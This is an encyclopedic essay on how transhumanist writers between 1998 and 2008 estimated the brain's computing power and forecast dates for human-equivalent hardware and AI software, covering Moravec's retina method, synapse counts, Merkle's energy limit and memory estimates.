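# Forecasts of human-equivalent computer hardware and AI software in the transhumanist debate, 1998 to 2008

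## The forecast, its authors and its units

Around 2000, a handful of writers tried to work out when computers would become as powerful as the human brain, and when programs as intelligent as people would follow. Most of them belonged to the transhumanist movement or wrote for its readers. Transhumanists want to use technology to push human abilities and lifespans well past their present limits, and they wanted a date because a machine that could think as well as a person would affect nearly everything else they hoped for or feared. To get one, they estimated how much computation a brain does each second and when falling computer prices would make that much affordable. Between 1998 and 2008, this method produced dates for human-equivalent hardware from 2004 to well past 2050, with the best-known ones before 2030.

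Human-equivalent hardware is a computer that can do as much useful computation per second as a human brain, by some stated estimate. The estimate has to be stated because there is no agreed figure for the brain. Human-equivalent software is a set of programs that perform intellectual tasks as well as a person does, given sufficient hardware. If the software arrives later than the hardware, the time between them is the software lag. Much later, the foundation Open Philanthropy published a best guess of around 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second for running one particular type of brain model, but warned that this was not the single number "equivalent" to a brain.

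### The people and where they published

Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, where many people first came across transhumanist ideas. The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), granted that the postings varied a great deal in quality, but thought the best were in some respects well ahead of the printed literature.

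In early 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the subject academically respectable. The association published an online Journal of Transhumanism. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, announced its first issue on 23 March 1998 in a post headed *ANNOUNCEMENT*, and attached the abstract of a paper on computer hardware and the brain. The journal soon became the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Walker (2001), then its editor, explained in a mailing-list post that the word "transhumanism" had been a conversation stopper among academic philosophers. (The official *Journal History* puts the renaming in November 2004, but Walker's post is three years older and already uses the new name.)

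The paper in that first issue was *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec argued that AI programs improve at the pace that researchers get faster machines, and that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. Bostrom had written his own forecast, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), a few months earlier. It set out a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

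Robin Hanson, an economist and a regular on the Extropians list who later edited the journal, wrote one of its commentaries on Moravec. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) said the article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales, but complained that Moravec had not tried to answer obvious objections. Anders Sandberg, another regular on the list, was a neuroscience student in Sweden in the late 1990s. By 2008 he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he and Bostrom wrote the group's most detailed technical study, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). It examines what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a faithful software copy of it.

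Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, said in Edge's *The Singularity* that he began studying technology trends to time his product launches. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated the growth of computing power as one case of a much wider acceleration. His forecast dates reached a far larger public than the journal did.

The critic among these authors was Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, musician and pioneer of virtual reality who was not part of the transhumanist movement. His essay *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) appeared on Edge, a website edited by John Brockman that published essays by scientists and technologists with replies from their peers. In it, he attacked a set of beliefs he named "cybernetic totalism", including the idea that computers would overtake people in about 2020. He did not dispute that hardware was improving exponentially, but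 he objected to the state of software.

### How the forecast works

Katja Grace, a researcher at the project AI Impacts, later gathered the published analyses she could find of when human-level AI would arrive. About half of them, as Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, found, rested on extrapolated hardware. The method comes down to four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does.
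2. Extrapolate the falling price of computing power.
3. Choose a price threshold, meaning the sum someone will spend on one human-equivalent computer, and find the year in which the hardware gets that cheap.
4. Guess how much longer the software will take, and add it on.

Each step involves a judgement that the final date doesn't show. At the first, nobody knows how much of the activity inside a brain cell is computation and how much is upkeep. At the third, forecasters chose very different hardware prices. Moravec and Kurzweil mostly asked about a $1,000 machine, Sandberg and Bostrom about a $1 million one, and Bostrom in 1998 about the best supercomputer in the world, which cost nearly $100 million. Grace suspected that people pick low prices to be safe, because anyone would build a human-level AI for $1,000. But they would also build one for $1 million, and she estimated that the two thresholds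 were about fifteen years apart.

Her doubt about the fourth step is more fundamental. Better software can often substitute for hardware, so AI may not have to wait for human-equivalent hardware, as the recipe assumes. In the board game Go, the strong program MoGo running 64 simulated games could match the weak program FatMan running 1,024. Human-level AI could arrive before human-equivalent hardware if programmers turn out to be better designers than evolution was, or need far more hardware if they turn out to be worse. In chess, human-level play had already arrived before human-equivalent hardware. I find it hard to see how the recipe could account for this without being changed, since its first step sets the hardware requirement before considering the software.

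### The units

A computer carries out instructions, which are elementary steps such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a number from memory. Moravec measures computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In 1990 a low-end personal computer costing $1,000 ran at about 1 MIPS. Calculating machines had taken ninety years to reach that speed, as Kurzweil noted in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, and around 2000 the industry was adding another MIPS to the $1,000 computer every day. Moravec puts the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

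FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.7 × 0.052. Scientific simulations consist largely of these operations, so the Top500 list ranks supercomputers by FLOPS. The usual prefixes are tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) and exa (10¹⁸).

"Ops" (operations per second) and "cps" (calculations per second) are looser units. Bostrom used ops for the rated speed of supercomputers, for Moravec's instructions, and for bits of information passing between brain cells. Kurzweil's cps counts signals handled at the connections between neurons. His price curve from 2000 onwards also assumes special hardware that does only this sort of calculation, at a hundredth of the usual cost or less. Kurzweil reckoned that this assumption brought his forecast dates forward by about six years.

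Units of computing speed are not interchangeable. Even within one unit, a machine's rating can depend on its task. Moravec rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at 3 million MIPS when playing chess and about a thousand MIPS for anything else. Sandberg and Bostrom compared MIPS and FLOPS across many real computers and found that the two rise together, but that the conversion factor varies at least a hundredfold from machine to machine.

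Small discrepancies nonetheless have little effect on the forecast date, because the price trend is exponential. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, the range Bostrom used, an error of a factor of two or three moves the date by one to two and a half years, and a tenfold error moves it by three to five. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, halved the estimate and kept the year. A hundredfold error, however, moves the date by seven to ten years at Bostrom's rates, and by nearly thirteen at the slower rate that Sandberg and Bostrom measured for ordinary computers, a tenfold gain every 6.4 years.

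The debate also used "Moore's law" in more than one sense. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. He was describing chip density, not price or speed. Bostrom first defined the law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months, but in a note he proposed using the name for exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Most of the debate used it in that sense. Kurzweil kept the narrow meaning. He expected chip components to stop shrinking by 2019 and the price trend to continue, as it had through four earlier technologies. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said computation per dollar had increased a billionfold since his student days, and stressed that Moore's law was only part of the trend.

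### The main dates

Human-equivalent hardware by 2050 was one of several forecasts, and a late one for this group. The year appears throughout the literature, but attached to different claims. Moravec thought that machines would match people at everything, including physical and social skills, within about half a century of 1998. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 would buy the combined processing power of all human brains on Earth by 2050. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom defended a "substantial probability" that machines would outsmart humans within 50 years, which is a claim about intelligence rather than about when the hardware would arrive. Only Sandberg and Bostrom gave mid-century as a date for human-equivalent hardware, and they had a demanding case in mind, a working copy of a whole brain that models the electrical behaviour of its cells in detail.

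The table gives the main forecasts. Kurzweil's software date comes from a later list of his predictions in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*.

| Forecaster | Written | Brain estimate | Hardware date | Software date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1997–98 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ ops | 2004–2008 (low estimate) or 2015–2024 (high), best supercomputer | Necessary brain science by about 2012 |
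| Moravec | 1997–98 | 100 million MIPS | 2020s, $1,000 machine | No separate date; all human skills within about 50 years |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ cps | 2010, supercomputer; 2020–2023, $1,000 machine | 2030, in Computerwoche |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simple model of each neuron | 2008 | 10¹⁸ FLOPS | 2019 or 2042, $1 million machine | No separate date |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical model | 2008 | 10²² FLOPS | 2033 or 2068, $1 million machine | No separate date |

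Each of the last two rows gives two years, the earlier based on the price trend for supercomputers and the later on the trend for ordinary machines. For the detailed model, changing only the price trend moves the date by 35 years, which is more than the gap between Bostrom's earliest and latest dates.

The software forecast is much weaker than the hardware forecast. Bostrom called his fifteen-year estimate for the brain science "a wild guess", and it covers only discovering the basic principles of how the brain learns, not building a working system. In a March 2008 postscript, he said that he had been outlining a case rather than giving his own odds, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

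## Measuring the brain by comparison with robot vision

Moravec got his figure of 100 million MIPS by comparing a small piece of nervous tissue with computer programs that do a similar job. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and he knew from building robots that could see roughly how much computing power vision requires. He estimated that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. Once he had estimated how many instructions per second would match the retina, he could scale that number up to the size of the brain.

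### The retina calculation

The retina does more than record light. Its 100 million or so neurons process the image before anything leaves the eye, and the results travel to the brain along the fibres of about a million ganglion cells, which make up the optic nerve. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling either an edge (a difference in brightness between neighbouring points) or motion (a change in brightness over time). Moravec counted this as a million detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one detection of the same kind, so the sum is:

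1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

Hans Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Some of these inputs are less certain than they look. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the report behind Open Philanthropy's figure of 10¹⁵, traces the ten repetitions a second to an earlier book by Moravec. Ten a second is about the rate at which separate pictures start to look like continuous movement, but Moravec acknowledged in the book that people can still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used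 nearly the same method with 100 repetitions a second, and so estimated ten times as much computation for the retina.

Moravec knew that scaling up from the retina to the whole brain was the weak point. In KurzweilAI's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called it a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along. It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, he argued briefly that although most of the brain remains mysterious, its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system.

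### What the figure measures

The figure of 100 million MIPS is an estimate of the computing power that the most efficient program would need to do what a brain does. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. The rating doesn't depend on how an animal produces the behaviour. A van that could steer itself along a road using 100 MIPS has about the same rating as a housefly.

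A rate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. A neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second, which would leave one instruction per pulse. Moravec agreed that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without modelling them individually. Such a program would have a million instructions per second.

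This is why Moravec's number is so much lower than estimates for whole brain emulation, which has to copy the cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives the range in Sandberg and Bostrom's study as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, so even the lowest estimate is about ten times Moravec's, if one instruction counts as one floating-point operation. Both could be right, because the brain may use steps that a program doing the same job can skip. Markus Meister, a biologist at Caltech, gives an example in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). Connections between neurons are noisy, so the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent a single quantity. Silicon isn't noisy, so Meister expects human-level AI to need less computation than scaling up from the retina would suggest.

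Moravec's figure depends on efficient programs, which someone has to find. Such programs already existed for detecting edges and motion, so he could use the retina as a yardstick. For most of what the brain does, there were no programs to compare, and he assumed that equally efficient ones were possible.

### Volume or neuron count

Sandberg, commenting on the paper, found the brain estimates "fairly robust" but questioned whether the retina is typical of the brain. It is a repetitive structure, highly optimised for one purpose. It also has to be flat to work, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might pack in significantly more computing power.

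Sandberg also thought it was wrong to scale by volume, because the two tissues are built so differently. He preferred to count neurons. He assumed 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons for the brain and 10⁸ for the retina, which made the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times larger, not 100,000 times. From this he concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small".

That is backwards. A smaller ratio gives a smaller brain estimate: 1,000 MIPS times 1,000 to 10,000 is 1 million to 10 million MIPS. If neurons are the right thing to count, Moravec's figure is ten to a hundred times too large. (Sandberg may still have been right to think it too small, since a separate estimate of his, from groups of neurons in the cortex, came out a hundred times higher than Moravec's. But the retina comparison doesn't support him.)

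Moravec's reply did not mention the slip. He defended using volume as the measure on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favor the most computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. A single neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 connections each. He admitted that relying on the retina could make his brain figure too high or too low. The retina has to be thin and transparent, and vision matters so much to survival that the retina may have evolved to be unusually dense in computation, which would make the figure too high. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, and better designs may have evolved there, which would make the figure too low.

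Because Moravec scaled by volume, his numbers imply that a neuron in the retina is equivalent to 10 instructions per second and a neuron in the brain to 1,000. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the mid-1980s he too had scaled by neuron count and got 10 million MIPS. He changed to volume for his 1998 book because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. *Natural Language Processing* (1996), a conference paper on how much computing language programs need, still credited Moravec with the earlier figure of 10 million MIPS for the brain.

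The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, is a good reason to distrust neuron counts as a measure of computing. According to Carlsmith, it holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and it uses less than 10% of its energy. Most of its neurons are tiny cells with few connections. An estimate based on neuron counts would attribute about 80% of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, which is hard to believe because some people born without one have only mild intellectual impairments.

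Moravec therefore had the stronger argument about what to measure, but his measurement is more doubtful. His paper describes a retina less than a centimetre square, and he later gave its weight as 0.02 grams. Carlsmith also cites figures from Rahul Sarpeshkar, who puts the retina at 25 square centimetres and 0.4 grams, 20 times the weight Moravec gave. By those figures, the brain is only about 4,000 times the size of the retina, and Moravec's method gives about 4 million MIPS for the brain. The table applies Carlsmith's scaling factors to Moravec's 1,000 MIPS.

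| What is compared | Brain as a multiple of the retina | Resulting brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 million to 10 million MIPS |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 million MIPS |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 million to 100 million MIPS |
| Connections between neurons | 100,000 to 1 million | 100 million to 1 billion MIPS |

With the heavier estimate of the retina, volume and neuron count give similar results, which resolves most of the dispute between Moravec and Sandberg. Replacing 100 million MIPS with 4 million would bring a hardware date forward by five to seven years at the doubling times Bostrom used. Only counting connections gives an estimate higher than the one Moravec published.

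### Microtubules and other things the retina might be doing

Another commentator, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec treated the neuron as a simple on/off switch. Every neuron contains microtubules, stiff protein tubes that form part of the cell's internal skeleton, and Hughes thought networks of them might also process information. If they played a vital role, Moravec would have to raise his estimate at least a hundredfold.

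Moravec replied that his comparison started with what the whole retina does, not with neurons. He said a computer with 1,000 MIPS could do the same, whatever goes on inside the cells. Unless the retina was producing "results no one yet suspects", his comparison already included the contribution of every mechanism in it.

This is a good answer for the retina, but it leaves open the possibility that microtubules compute in the cortex and not in the eye. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who also commented on the paper, gave an argument against this possibility. Microtubules are found in all cells with a nucleus, so if thinking took place in them, it would be hard to explain why minds depend so heavily on brains. He saw no evidence that they had anything to do with computation. The standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a neuron's voltage changes as charged particles cross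 its membrane, already predicted the behaviour of neurons in the laboratory very well, and they don't treat the neuron as an on/off switch either. Carlsmith's report, 22 years later, still included no computation by microtubules in its estimates.

The more serious problem is the condition Moravec attached to his reply. Neuroscientists have found that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal when an expected flash does not appear, adjust to enormous changes in light level, and suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Carlsmith was not sure how much of this was known when Moravec made his estimate, but these other functions make the 1,000 MIPS figure incomplete.

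It is unclear how much computation the extra functions require. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks trained to predict the signals of individual ganglion cells, one for salamanders and the other for primates. Scaled up to a million ganglion cells, they would need roughly 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOPS, which is 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up again to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOPS.

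Carlsmith had good reason to take these results as only weak evidence for a higher number. The networks have to reproduce each cell's exact signals, which is harder than finding edges, and nobody had tried to find out how small the networks could be. The salamander model uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS on a patch of 2,500 pixels, while an ordinary image-recognition network needs about half as much to name the main object in ten pictures a second, each twenty times that size. Carlsmith also found it surprising that, if Moravec's estimate for detecting edges and motion was right, the functions he left out could multiply the required computation by 10,000 or more. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected that estimate to be accurate.

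Expert opinion has supported Moravec more than Sandberg did on whether the retina is typical of neural circuits. Meister told Open Philanthropy that the retina is not particularly simplistic compared with other circuits. He said it probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every chemical messenger known in the brain. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit, though he had not done the calculation himself. But he thought it reasonable to assume that experience changes the retina less than it changes other circuits. This difference matters because a brain has to learn as well as perceive, and edge detectors of Moravec's kind do not learn.

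Carlsmith gave the retina comparison less weight than estimates built up from the activity of neurons and their connections, which he thought pointed to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Moravec's 10¹⁴ falls inside that range. Researchers still use Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts it rather than making a new estimate.

### The chess check

Moravec had one piece of evidence from outside vision, Deep Blue's narrow win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions per second, and a chess program on a general-purpose computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position. Moravec multiplied these figures to rate the machine at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, though "hardly anyone else", could apply his brain to the strange problems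 of chess with an efficiency of 1/30. If so, Kasparov and Deep Blue were using about the same amount of computing power on the game, and their close match supported the brain estimate Moravec had derived from the retina.

The figure for Deep Blue is reasonably well supported. Hsu, who designed the chips, gives a figure of up to 40,000 instructions per position in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). His slides for the Hot Chips conference imply a range of 10,000 to 40,000, which puts the whole machine at 2 million to 8 million MIPS, or between 1/50 and 1/12 of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

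Moravec got the figure of 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's power by his own brain estimate, not by measuring how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. He judged the result plausible, but this is weak support for his estimate, because a figure of a billion MIPS for the brain would have given about 1/300, which would have sounded plausible too. The check does count somewhat against very low estimates. If the brain were capable of only 4 million MIPS, Kasparov would have needed about three-quarters of it for chess, which is hard to reconcile with everything else a brain does during a game.

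Even that assumes that Deep Blue played chess efficiently, which it probably didn't. Its designers relied on raw speed to search an average of fourteen half-moves ahead, and did not try to make it recognize patterns or form plans as people do. According to Hsu's slides, a single Deep Blue chip, equivalent to 25,000 to 100,000 MIPS, appeared to play like a strong grandmaster. By Moravec's reasoning, a grandmaster of that strength would use between 1/4,000 and 1/1,000 of the brain.

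## Measuring the brain by counting synapses, energy and memory

Few estimates of the brain's computing power start from the retina, as Moravec's did. Sandberg and Bostrom collected the published figures in 2008 and found that the most common method was simple multiplication. Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. If that signalling is where the brain does its computing, then counting the signals measures the computation:

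operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second per synapse, and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷ and called the units operations. Kurzweil used a figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ in his 1999 book and again in 2001. He had already calculated it in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992), a magazine column for librarians, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

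The table also includes a synapse count from Merkle's 1989 paper and two others from Sandberg and Bostrom's collection, one by Robert Freitas and one by a researcher named Dix.

| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Signals per second | Operations or bits per signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ synapses in all | – | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
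| Dix, 2005 | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 1992 and 1999 | 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹¹ | 5,000 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Bostrom's product is 2,500 times Freitas's because four seemingly modest differences in their inputs are multiplied together. Bostrom assumed ten times as many neurons, five times as many synapses on each, ten times as many signals and five times as many bits.

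Two of Bostrom's inputs are easy to question. He counted every bit as an operation, although a computer can process a five-bit number in one instruction. Without that factor of five, his total would be 5 × 10¹⁶. The signalling rate matters more. Many neurons can fire 100 times a second, but firing uses so much energy that probably fewer than 1% of the neurons in the cortex can be substantially active at once. If 1% fired 100 times a second and the rest stayed silent, the average would be one signal per second, and Bostrom's original total would drop to 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

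Sandberg counted groups of neurons instead, in a comment that appeared alongside Hanson's in the 1998 exchange on Moravec's paper. The cortex's 30 billion neurons seem to form columns of about 100, each representing a single "state". Sandberg rounded this to 10⁸ columns and assumed that each connects to about 1% of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Without the rounding, the total would have been about 10¹⁷, because 30 billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10⁸ and the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns.

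Moravec rejected the whole approach, replying that a count of switching events is a poor measure of computation because a system's structure greatly affects how much useful work each event does. "It is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it," he wrote. A signal count measures real activity, but it equals the brain's useful computation only if nearly every signal contributes something separate.

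### Why Bostrom treated his figure as an upper bound

Bostrom said the brain's true processing power could not be much higher than 10¹⁷ operations per second but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the background noise. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low end of his range and saw no reason to think the retina was more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected the retina to be less redundant, since evolution had probably optimised a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than it had optimised thought.

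Bostrom also considered reasons to raise his estimate. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs, and simulating it in steps of one millisecond instead of ten would multiply the estimate by ten. He left the figure alone because he believed the other numbers behind it were too high. He agreed that the balance of chemical messengers is crucial to how the brain works, but dismissed it as a source of extra computation because it holds very little information compared with the pattern of synapses.

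The choice between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ depends partly on what programmers will know when they build the first human-equivalent machine. The lower figure would be enough only if they had the efficient programs Moravec had in mind, each replacing about a thousand neurons. Bostrom expected that anyone who understood the brain well enough to copy it neuron by neuron could also design such programs. But he noted that programmers might first need a working brain model to study, in which case the first machine would need something closer to the higher figure.

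Even 10¹⁷ is an upper limit only if a simple standard unit can replace a real neuron. Bostrom thought this "a good bet", but acknowledged that nobody knew how much of the cell's detail mattered. Neuroscientists modelling a cell's chemistry can always use more computing power by adding detail.

### Kurzweil's lower figure

By 2005, Kurzweil was giving one figure for reproducing the brain's functions and another for simulating its cells in detail. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts the detailed simulation at 10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations per signal, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second. The last factor covers the complicated ways neurons and their connections respond to signals. Kurzweil based his forecasts on the other figure, 10¹⁶, which he described in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* as what it would take to provide "a functional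 equivalent to all the regions of the brain".

Kurzweil scaled up from several parts of the brain, as Moravec had done from the retina. A program that located sounds as well as people do needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second, and the regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need around 10¹⁴. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations per second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Kurzweil then chose 10¹⁶ to be safe. The margin was sensible because scaling up from the cerebellum's tiny neurons probably underestimates what the rest of the brain needs.

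The change from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ was therefore small in size, but it also changed what was being measured. The older figure counted signals at connections, while the newer one estimated useful work and included a safety margin of a factor of ten to a hundred.

### Merkle's energy limit

Merkle tried to limit the number of signals from the brain's power supply, which is easier to measure than the average firing rate. Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, posted his paper to the newsgroup sci.nanotech in June 1989, two months before it appeared in the newsletter *Foresight Update*. The argument has five steps:

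1. The brain uses about 25 watts. A good part of that does no computing, so Merkle allowed 10 watts for nerve signals.
2. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the signal jumps from gap to gap. Merkle treated one jump as the basic operation.
3. The fibre's membrane stores electric charge, which each jump discharges and the cell must then restore. For a small gap and the insulated stretch beside it, the capacitance is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and the effective voltage 0.11 volts. The stored energy is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.
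4. Ten watts is 10 joules per second. Dividing by 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules gives at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.
5. People can recognise a picture in about 100 milliseconds, and crossing a synapse takes about one millisecond, so the signal crosses at most 100 synapses. It travels about 100 millimetres in that time. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to about one synapse operation.

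The first four steps give a good upper limit because Merkle assumed small gaps and ignored several other energy costs, both of which raise the estimate. He thought the result was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

The fifth step is much weaker because it counts only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another. A neuron's fibre branches, so each time the neuron fires, its signal can reach thousands of synapses in parallel. The energy limit is therefore a better guide to how far nerve signals can travel each second than to how many synapses they reach.

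Merkle drew his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ from three methods: the energy limit, his synapse count of 10¹⁶, and his version of the retina comparison, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Sandberg and Bostrom's table lists the range beside the energy method alone. Merkle was not surprised that the retina comparison gave the lowest answer, because it counts additions, and an addition seems to accomplish more than a single signal crossing a synapse does.

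Thomas Donaldson dismissed a possible tenfold error in the estimate as trivia, since for him the central issue was what the number meant. Merkle answered him on the newsgroup that June. Donaldson's is a fair challenge to any count of signals, and Moravec later put much the same one to Sandberg.

Physics also sets a much looser limit on any device that erases information. As Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) explains, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one of Merkle's jumps uses nearly two million times the minimum. The brain's full 25 watts would be enough for roughly 8 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

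### How much the brain remembers

A machine that matches the brain also needs enough memory. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, assumed that each synapse has enough distinguishable states to store one byte. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 million megabytes. Sandberg said that experience with computer models of neurons seemed to support one byte per synapse. The theoretical work that he and Bostrom reviewed ten years later suggests between a quarter of a bit and 5 bits per synapse, which is less than the 8 bits in a byte.

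Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research (not the physicist Rolf Landauer), measured what people remember instead of counting synapses. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would help. To correct for lucky guesses, he compared their scores with those of people who had not seen the material. He then divided the information retained by the time spent learning it. The result was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to a little more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

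This is nearly a million times less than one byte per synapse. One contributor to the Extropians list cited it to argue against the idea that people store a full record of their experience, which would take about 10¹⁸ bits. Merkle concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed in 1988, if someone knew how to organise it.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Merkle himself noted that Landauer had not measured skills such as riding a bicycle, or the working memory that people use while thinking. The title of Landauer (1988), *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, states the main limitation. A person's memories may take up little storage, but the brain also needs capacity to store and use them.

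Landauer's estimate of what people remember has held up fairly well. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, cite two later studies of memory capacity whose results, roughly 10 and 14 bits per item, fall within Landauer's range. Their best guess is that an adult English speaker has learned 12.5 million bits of information about the language, mostly the meanings of words. That is about 1% of Landauer's total.

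Other measurements of behaviour give similarly small numbers. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put human information throughput at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion. They consider this gap unexplained and ask why the brain needs billions of neurons to process so little information. Until someone explains the gap, neither the small estimates from behaviour nor the large ones from anatomy can settle how much hardware a machine would need.

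### Speed or memory as the bottleneck

Bostrom argued that speed would be harder to achieve than memory. Throughout the history of computing, machines have had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second. He assumed that a synapse stores about one byte but passes 100 signals per second. A conventional computer fast enough to handle the signals would therefore have far more memory than it needed.

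Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS of processing speed and 100 million megabytes of memory, or one megabyte per MIPS, the usual ratio for computers. He thought the match made sense because a machine with that ratio takes about a second to run through its whole memory, and people build computers to work at a human pace. He could forecast from speed alone because he expected memory to keep up with it. Bostrom accepted that with Moravec's thousandfold reduction in the speed required, memory might become the tighter limit by a factor of about ten, but he expected the same shortcuts to reduce the memory required too.

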